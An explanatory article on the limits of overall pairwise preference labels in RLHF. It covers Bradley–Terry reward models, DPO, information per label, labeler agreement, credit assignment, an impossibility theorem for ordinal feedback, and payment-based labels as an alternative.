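# Why overall pairwise preference labels are a low-information and confounded training signal

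## How a pairwise preference label is collected and used

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a human labeler preferred. After its first training, a language model can only continue text in the style of the documents it learned from. Developers use preference labels to turn it into an assistant whose answers people like. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce answers that score well.

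The standard preference label is both pairwise and holistic. It records that one answer is better than another without grading either, and it records a single judgment of overall quality, with no separate judgments of accuracy, completeness, length or tone. Critics of the format argue that such a label carries very little information and confounds the qualities it covers. For instance, if longer answers also tend to be more complete, a preference for them cannot show whether the labeler was rewarding length or completeness.

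### From the labeler's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks whether water boils faster on a mountain, and the developer samples two answers from the model. Answer A is short, hedged and correct: water usually boils a little sooner at altitude because lower air pressure lowers the boiling point, though the stove matters too. Answer B is a long bulleted list in a confident tone. It gives the same explanation but adds that food therefore cooks faster, which is false because the boiling water is cooler, so pasta takes longer. The labeler reads both and picks B.

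The case is invented, but the choice is plausible. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The workers chatted with a model and, at each of its turns, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses to continue with.

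Other early projects used different formats to collect comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and gathered about 65,000 comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so that nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Those 36 are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. Whatever the format, the usual training record is a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

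The reward model typically starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r$, for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and they nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. For the two answers about boiling water it reads

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

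The chance that the labeler prefers B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimizes, on average over all the labels, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

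Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. The formula gives B a 38% chance of being the labeler's choice, since $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. The labeler chose B, so the loss is $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$, and the next update raises B's score and lowers A's. If the two scores end up swapped, the predicted chance rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. Scores of 11.0 for B and 10.5 for A would give the same figures, because the formula uses only the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores until answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

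Applying the formula to labelers' verdicts instead of chess results requires several assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one standard reading, which assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each labeler adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. The paper also notes that preference data are sparse. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, 130 models had each played more than 26,000 matches on average, whereas an answer in a preference dataset is normally compared with one other answer, once.

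A single comparison between A and B is too little data to estimate a score for either. The reward model computes scores from features of the text, such as bullets, hedges or physics content, so labels on thousands of other answers with those features also affect the scores of A and B. This makes sparse labels usable, but it also means a feature can raise scores merely because it tends to appear in winning answers.

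In the last stage the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

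where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Part of the penalty's purpose is to keep the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model has had practice. The score $r$ arrives once, for the whole answer. B's false sentence about cooking and its true sentences about air pressure share one number.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so training directly raises the policy's probability of writing B relative to that of writing A.

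### What the stored label leaves out

The record for the boiling-water question contains the prompt, the two answers and the fact that B won. It does not contain the labeler's reason, which could have been the bullets, the length, the confident tone, the extra point about cooking, or some mixture of these. It also does not mark where the error is, so the sentence about cooking counts as part of the winning answer like any other. The record omits both how much better the labeler thought B was and how certain they were, which are different things because a labeler can be quite sure that an answer is only slightly better. The entry would be the same whether the labeler was a physics teacher or someone guessing at the end of a long shift.

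Some of the information that labelers provide is discarded before training. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to place each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and to justify the choice in one or two sentences. But according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces such judgments to chosen and rejected before fitting the Bradley–Terry loss. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, list the degree of preference and the reasons for it among the things that comparisons and rankings lack.

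### Pairwise and holistic labels

An overall preference label lacks a grade because it is pairwise, and it lacks a reason mostly because it is holistic. A label can have either property without the other. The grid below shows the four combinations, each with a possible label for the boiling-water question and a real case.

| | Overall quality | One named criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Two answers compared** | "B is better than A." Stiennon and colleagues asked for the better of two summaries. | "A is more accurate than B." Bai and colleagues, in a separate dataset, asked for the more harmful of two responses. |
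| **One answer judged alone** | "B gets 6 out of 7." Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings of overall quality from 1 to 7 when evaluating their models. | "B contains a false claim." Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers mark, yes or no, whether an answer made things up. |

Moving along a row or down a column changes only one property. A labeler who was asked only about accuracy and checked the facts would choose A, but the label still wouldn't show how bad B's error was. If a labeler instead gave B an overall score of six out of seven, that score would still combine the effects of its bullet points and its mistake.

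An overall preference label is both pairwise and holistic, and an experiment may test only one of these properties. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared overall choices between two translations with overall ratings of single translations, which tests the pairwise property but not the holistic one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested overall comparisons against rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for scoring one answer at a time. That changes both properties at once, so if one method does better, the result does not show which property made the difference.

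### Why developers chose comparisons

The most obvious advantage of pairwise comparison is speed. Christiano and colleagues, whose work on simulated robots and Atari games supplied the template for RLHF, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Choosing between them took three to five seconds on average. Reading two pieces of text takes longer than watching two short clips, but the labeler still only has to click once per pair.

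Comparisons also need no shared scale. Two people who like a response equally may rate it four and three out of five, but "B is better" means roughly the same from both. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to provide consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

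For some tasks, people can recognize a good result but could not produce one. It is hard to make a simulated one-legged robot demonstrate a backflip, or to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues taught the robot to do it with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Much writing is similar. Lambert gives the example of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, where most people would have a preference even though there is no correct answer.

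It is less clear how far the first two advantages hold for text. In the experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, 14 students compared pairs of English translations from German, and 16 students rated the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was almost identical, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Individual students repeated their own judgments more consistently when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The students found comparing only slightly easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease. A reward model learned better from the corrected ratings than from the comparisons. The study was small and used single sentences, but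 it suggests that statistical correction can fix much of the shared-scale problem.

*JudgmentBench* gives stronger support to comparison. For 30 tasks, practicing attorneys judged legal work that the researchers had generated at three intended levels of quality, either by scoring it with a rubric or by choosing between two documents. The comparisons took less than half as long as the rubric scoring and recovered the intended order better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15. The gap is much narrower for individual judgments (0.67 against 0.54 on a scale of pairwise wins), so pooling some fifty comparisons per task presumably widened it. Yang and colleagues also note that pooled comparisons are harder to break down into reusable criteria or to audit.

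### Where pairwise labels are still in use

Since InstructGPT, other training signals have replaced pairwise comparisons for some tasks. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a labeler's preference. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, where a language model judges each criterion and the results are combined into one reward. Yang and colleagues call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision when nobody can verify the answer.

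A single current model may use all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following, and a rubric judge for research reports. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it to compare each new response with a fixed reference answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes replacing such models with rubrics, acknowledges that most reinforcement learning for general-purpose models still relies on reward models that output a single score.

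Human comparisons also remain in demand. Wang and colleagues collected more than 40,000 labeled pairs from over 6,400 annotators, arguing that qualities such as a story's pace or plot are hard to check automatically. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses.

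Some methods that use rubrics still depend on preference labels. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to score answers by them, and rewards both when the scores match the human choice in a preference pair. If the boiling-water label were in the training set, training would reward rubrics that score B above A.

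## How much information one comparison carries

The label on the boiling-water question can take only two values, A or B, and that caps what a reward model can learn from it. Information theory measures the amount in bits. One bit is what a person gains by learning which of two equally likely things happened. With $N$ equally likely outcomes the gain is $\log_2 N$, so a choice among eight is worth three bits. When the two outcomes of a comparison have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the average gain is

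$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$. Anything known in advance lowers it. If a labeler picks the longer answer nine times in ten and the developers know this, each verdict brings them only 0.47 bits on average.

Splitting one judgment into many training records does not increase the information it can carry. When contractors ranked nine answers for Ouyang and colleagues, each ranking produced 36 comparisons. But nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits.

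### What disagreement costs

Labelers slip, guess and differ in taste, so a real label carries less than one bit. The rate at which they agree gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose that every pair has an underlying preference, meaning the answer that most of a very large panel would choose. Suppose also that each labeler matches it with probability $q$, independently of other labelers, equally often on every pair, and regardless of which answer is the better one. Two labelers agree when both match it or both miss it, so their agreement rate is

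$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

At 73% agreement, $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$ and $q \approx 0.84$. Someone who sees the label still has $H(0.84) \approx 0.64$ bits of uncertainty about the underlying preference. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the label removes the other 0.36 bits. At 63% agreement, the same calculation gives $q \approx 0.75$, and the label removes about 0.20 bits.

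Published rates cluster around the first of these figures. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons, and labelers agreed with the researchers on 77%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 73% for the InstructGPT labelers. More expertise and more time do not seem to help much. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They agreed 71% of the time. That would be about a third of a bit by the formula, which fits only loosely here because the experts could also call a tie.

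Yes-or-no verdicts can be less noisy than this. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, had human raters check single facts, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. The raters scored 99.8% on the same kind of agreement measure. About 69% of the verdicts were passes, so each carried nearly 0.9 bits. The tasks differ from those in *GDPval*, but the contrast suggests that much of the noise comes from asking about overall quality and relatively little from offering only two options.

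The assumption that labelers err equally often on every pair is false. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% on hard pairs to about 85% on easy ones. This variation affects the estimate only moderately. If labelers were never wrong on 46% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, and their average label would carry 0.46 bits. No other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives more, so under the remaining assumptions the true figure lies between 0.36 and 0.46 bits.

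Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In *TaP* (2025), language models that labeled 300 pairs of answers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. The formula would give 0.7 bits for each of their labels. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the formula counts agreement on a mistake the same as agreement on a correct answer. The same problem arises when two people both pick B because they like bullet points. The 0.36 bits are information about what labelers tend to prefer, including any tastes they share.

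Developers could reduce the noise by collecting several labels per pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three labelers was more reliable than a single labeler's. With $q = 0.84$, the majority would be right 93% of the time and carry 0.64 bits. Three labels on three different pairs would carry 1.09 bits in total, which is a good reason to label each pair once.

### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

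Some comparisons are worth much more than others. Let $d$ be the true difference between two answers' scores, so that under the Bradley–Terry model the better answer wins with probability $\sigma(d)$. Write $y=1$ if it wins and $y=0$ if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is $y\log\sigma(d)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(d))$, and its slope with respect to $d$ simplifies to $y-\sigma(d)$. The variance of that slope is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity:

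$$I(d)=\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d)).$$

With $n$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(d)}$. The table gives the values for three gaps. Its last column shows how much information a single label gives about the order alone, if both orders seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Score gap $d$ | Chance that the better answer wins | Fisher information about the gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Bits about which answer is better |
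|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 226 | 0.87 |

When one answer is much better than the other, a label almost certainly identifies the better answer but gives little information about the size of the gap. The better answer wins 982 times in 1,000 with a gap of 4, and about 998 times with a gap of 6. The worse answer rarely wins in either case, so a single win by the better answer is almost no evidence about which gap is the true one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

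A close pair can be uninformative too. If $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ list the text features that a reward model uses to score the two answers, the information that one pair gives about the features' weights is

$$p(1-p)\,(\Phi_B-\Phi_A)(\Phi_B-\Phi_A)^\top,$$

where $p$ is the chance that B wins. Two nearly identical answers make the first factor as large as it can be, but the second almost vanishes. The ideal pair has similar scores and very different text. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to send to labelers, and classical design methods applied to the reward model's last layer gave the best and most stable results.

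Wide gaps between answers' scores help when the goal is to rank the answers rather than measure the gaps. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a moderately wrong estimate will not reverse the order of two answers whose scores are far apart. When they spaced out the true scores in a simulation without changing their order, the model learned the order more accurately, especially from few labels. But filling the dataset with very easy or very hard pairs hurt accuracy, because such pairs covered too few of the differences the model later had to judge.

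Both groups' ideas resemble those used in attempts to measure how informative a whole preference dataset is. Shen, Sharma and Qin used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the two answers in each pair were, and classed dissimilar pairs as high in information. Training on those pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

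Pukdee and colleagues proposed a measure called connectivity, which captures how well the training pairs cover the test comparisons. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on one, UltraFeedback, using test labels from another reward model. Pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset had wider score gaps than pairs from a collection of Reddit answers but only about a fifth of the connectivity, and they produced lower accuracy (74% against 78%). UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82%, with less connectivity than the Reddit pairs but wider gaps. How informative a pair is therefore depends partly on the model trained on it and the answers that model will have to score.

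### One verdict for hundreds of words

If the two answers are 300 words each, 0.36 bits is less than a thousandth of a bit per word. The label does not show which words led to the preference. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of working this out during training the credit assignment problem.

Consider a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. After the labeler picks B, the update to the weights is proportional to

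$$(1-p)\,(\Phi_B-\Phi_A),$$

where $p$ is now the chance the model had given B. The label determines only the sign. The direction comes entirely from the difference between the two texts, so the model increases the weight of everything that B has more of, from its bullets to the false claim about pasta. The correct explanation of air pressure appears in both answers and largely cancels out. Other labels will push some of these weights back down, for instance when a bulleted answer loses, and the model has to rely on such cases to separate the features.

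The same problem arises when developers train the policy. The reward model usually computes its score at the last token of the answer, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field. Since the whole answer shares that score, the algorithm can identify which sentences helped only by sampling many answers and comparing their scores. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single update pushes up the log-probabilities of all of B's tokens with the same weight.

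People can easily infer the reason for a choice from one comparison because they know which reasons are plausible. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order did not, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats the two as equally likely explanations if both are among its features.

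They tested how much such knowledge improves predictions. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between movies. The researchers represented each option by 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 binary choices. They then had a language model propose reasons for choosing each option and condense these into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or humor. A preference model restricted to those ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies.

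Some participants also corrected the model's guesses about their reasons after each choice. This added another 2.3 to 4.5 points for dilemmas. For movies, it added 2.6 points when people could adjust the guesses on a five-level scale, and nothing when they could only confirm or delete them. The corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as participants made more.

### Scores, marks and written comments

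A pairwise label carries at most one bit, but other kinds of feedback can carry more. A score from one to ten can carry up to 3.3 bits. A labeler who marks one faulty passage in a 300-word answer chooses from 45,150 possible passages, so the mark can carry up to about 15 bits. The mark would also help with credit assignment, since it could identify the faulty sentence.

Written comments have by far the largest capacity. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can hold about 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times as much as a ten-point score. A reward model's numerical output, stored in a common 16-bit format, holds at most 16 bits. But 1,024 tokens of gibberish would have the same capacity as 1,024 tokens of good advice. The paper notes that the 17,600-bit figure is an upper limit and that the usable part may be far smaller.

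The results fit that warning. Ye and colleagues had a language model assess answers against a rubric and then either give a score or write general advice. When it wrote advice, a copy of the policy read it, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate that copy word by word. When each policy model supplied its own feedback, training on advice gave better results than training on scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests (40.0% versus 37.3% for one model and 50.8% versus 45.9% for another). When GPT-4o gave the feedback to the first model, scores worked slightly better on that benchmark, though advice worked better on most others. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 5,000. The experiment changed the training method as well as the feedback, and no human wrote any of the advice.

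*LILO* (2026), by Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, tests written comments against pairwise comparisons more directly. The task was to tune a system to a person's priorities by trying a few settings at a time. In one problem, the settings were a vehicle's dimensions and the priorities concerned its weight and safety. After each round, the person either compared pairs of results or answered a question in writing. A language model used the written answers to predict which of two results the person would prefer. Averaged over ten such problems, one written statement per round could outperform as many as 8 to 16 comparisons. A remark that safety matters more than weight helps predict the preferred design in nearly every pair, whereas a comparison directly covers only one.

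The judges were simulated. In the written condition, a language model played the decision maker, working from a description of the exact formula for how good each result was. Real people may not be able to describe their priorities so well. The comparisons were also idealized, because the researchers computed them from the same formula without any noise, which human labelers could not match. The advantage of writing was largest in the early rounds and shrank later. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not measure how much effort either kind of feedback would take. Their system also worked better when the language model converted the written comments into pairwise labels rather than numerical scores, so the pairwise format was useful even with written feedback.

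Human scores have a similar weakness. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by rating items from 1 to 5. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme ratings ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators agreed more on the rankings derived from comparisons. Part of the extra information a five-point rating can carry therefore reflects how each person uses the scale. Statistical correction can remove some of this effect, as it did for Kreutzer and colleagues.

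### Whether the missing bits matter

A pretrained language model can already write in many styles and contains a lot of information about most subjects. Preference labels may not need to carry much information if they only have to select among the model's existing behaviors. Choosing one of 1,000 candidate behaviors takes about 10 bits, which 28 labels would provide at 0.36 bits each if their information doesn't overlap.

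Stiennon and colleagues collected 65,000 comparisons of summaries, which at 0.36 bits each come to about 3 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. They used these comparisons to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. This small amount of information was evidently enough to change the model's behavior a great deal. It doesn't guarantee that the model learned the right behavior, because a label that rewards bullet points can carry as many bits as one that rewards accuracy.

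Reward models can also remain fairly accurate when their labels lose most of their information. Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. If the original labels were 84% reliable, this would cut the information in each from 0.36 bits to about 0.05. Yet across four datasets and four models, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, and with tens of thousands of labels, even a weak signal can be enough to rank the answers correctly. The predictions did become much less confident, with probabilities drifting toward 50%.

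Adding more labels improves reward models slowly. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their dataset raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. In the experiments by Shen, Sharma and Qin, gains on the dataset that benefited most were between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling, and larger models gained less than small ones. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, extra data often failed to raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Ten thousand pairs were often enough, and in one case a model trained on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset outperformed one trained on 140,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues. These results come from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are only a rough guide to current ones. Noise in the test labels also limits measured accuracy. If labelers match the underlying preference 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would score only 84%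 against their labels.

So far this section has counted information per label, but developers pay for labelers' time. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both for a simple task, teaching a classifier which words are positive and which are negative. People took 4.4 seconds to label one word, 6.5 seconds to pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, and 17.3 seconds to rank all four and mark where the positive ones ended. The study then simulated annotators from crowdsourced word ratings and counted how many responses the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. It needed 1,310 single labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings, which would take about 95, 51 and 55 minutes respectively. Both richer kinds of response nearly halved the time, but ranking took slightly longer than picking even though it needed fewer than half as many responses.

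Labelers comparing long answers spend most of their time reading. At 240 words a minute, a labeler needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers and about a second to click on one. After reading both, they could probably mark a bad sentence with little extra effort. Some richer labels take more work, such as rubric scoring, which was slow in *JudgmentBench*.

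## Why comparisons do not show how much better an answer is

Preference labels are ordinal feedback, which shows which of two answers is better. Cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Developers can collect more labels to make up for each one carrying little information, but that doesn't help when every label lacks the same information. Suppose a model gives a dangerous drug dose in answer to one prompt and misspells a word in answer to another, and labelers compare each answer with a corrected version. They will probably choose the correction nearly every time in both cases, so nothing in the dataset will show that the dose matters far more than the spelling.

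How much better an answer is matters because, in practice, training can't make every correction at once and improves some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal labels cannot settle such trade-offs in general. They start from a person's preferences between whole models, where a model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the person ranks models by the total

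$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the value of the answer to that person. A comparison of two answers to one prompt reveals only which has the higher $r$. The total also depends on the sizes of the differences, including how a difference on one prompt compares with a difference on another. According to the theorem, no algorithm that relies only on such comparisons, however many it has, can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

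The proof is short. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The careful model gives the right dose but misspells a word, and the polished model spells everything correctly but gives the dangerous dose. Now take two customers, with invented values for each correction:

| Customer | Value of the right dose | Value of the right spelling | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 0.2 | Careful |
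| Publisher of crime novels | 1 | 5 | Polished |

Both customers prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the right spelling to the wrong one, so they would label every pair identically. An algorithm that sees only the labels gets the same data from both and has to return the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them. More labels would not help, because the customers would agree on those too. Better labelers would not help either, because neither customer has made a mistake.

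Strength of preference can matter even on a single prompt, because a policy samples its answers and may occasionally produce a bad one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of choosing between a risky action that is usually good but sometimes catastrophic and a safe action that is always mediocre. Knowing that a good outcome is better than a mediocre one, and a mediocre one better than a catastrophic one, doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

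The theorem, however, requires success for every possible preference, so a single counterexample is enough to prove it. If one model is better on every prompt, comparisons identify it without information about strength. Ordinal training may also do well on average if large and small improvements are spread evenly between the available models. Experiments are needed to determine how often the missing information changes the choice of model.

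### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

The proof also assumes that a person always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Real labelers waver, and the Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how much they waver. If a share $p$ of labels favors one answer, the implied gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.4 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if the model is right about how people waver, many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal that person's values up to an additive constant. The hospital and the publisher would then produce different data, because they would waver on different pairs.

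Inferring how much better an answer is from how often people choose it assumes that people waver less when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would choose a corrected version over the original almost 100% of the time, whether the correction fixes a misspelling or dangerous medical advice. If both corrections win 99% of their comparisons, the formula gives both a gap of 4.6. The frequency seems to measure how easily people can tell which answer is better rather than how much better it is. A wrong dose is harder to spot than a misspelling, so its correction might even win less often.

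Preference datasets rarely contain the frequencies. With one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%, and at 100% the formula implies an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that a few labels can make an 80% preference look unanimous. With three independent labels, this happens about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). When the labels are unanimous, DPO's best fit gives the losing answer zero probability, however heavily developers weight the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A separate reward model is less vulnerable because in practice it never fits the labels that closely.

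Training a reward model gets around the shortage by pooling labels from many similar pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training recovers the probability that people prefer one answer to another or, if no set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, the closest approximation to them. Even then, any conclusion about how much better one answer is depends on the assumed link between probability and value. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods usually fix that link with a single sensitivity parameter, as though every label were equally decisive regardless of the labeler or prompt.

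Pooling comparisons across people can also hide which answer is better on average. Suppose 10% of users strongly prefer answer A, with a gap of 4, while the other 90% prefer B by 0.3. A is better on average, by $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.13$. Yet A wins only 48% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, because a strong preference can't raise a user's chance of choosing A above 100%. A population in which everyone prefers B by 0.075 would produce the same 48%. With one comparison per user, the data cannot distinguish these populations, even though A is better on average in the first and B in the second.

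Gölz and colleagues work out how costly this can be. They put every user's values between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ measure how sharply choices respond to them. If each user gives one comparison, then for any method there is some population on which the best achievable average value exceeds the method's by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. This is a worst case, and ordinary populations may lose much less. Adding users wouldn't raise the 40% limit, because the bound already assumes an unlimited number of them.

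### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas an answer rated five out of five is not five times as good as an answer rated one. The label is still pairwise and holistic, and differs from a preference label only in recording how much better one answer is than the other.

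To train on these labels, they replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared error,

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2,$$

where $w$ is the stated payment for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. They also prove that a reward model fitted to such payments leads to the best available model, provided that the payments cover every prompt and pair of answers and that they measure value accurately.

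Five labelers made more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from Bai and colleagues' dataset. They reported that stating a payment took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. A full answer about data structures received a high value, 6.34, when the other answer was a spreadsheet error message. An explanation of "nuclear family" that was slightly more formal than the other received 0.13.

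The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier economic research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research concerned other goods. Some labelers also valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. *PRISM-X* (2026) used real stakes. It had participants bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random and gave them access at cost price if their bid was high enough. A bid couldn't change the price, so participants did best by bidding the most they would actually pay. But this gives a value for a whole assistant, which developers would still need to divide among its individual answers.

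Income is a further problem, because a richer labeler may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. This puts the labelers on a common scale but removes any real difference in how much they care about answer quality overall.

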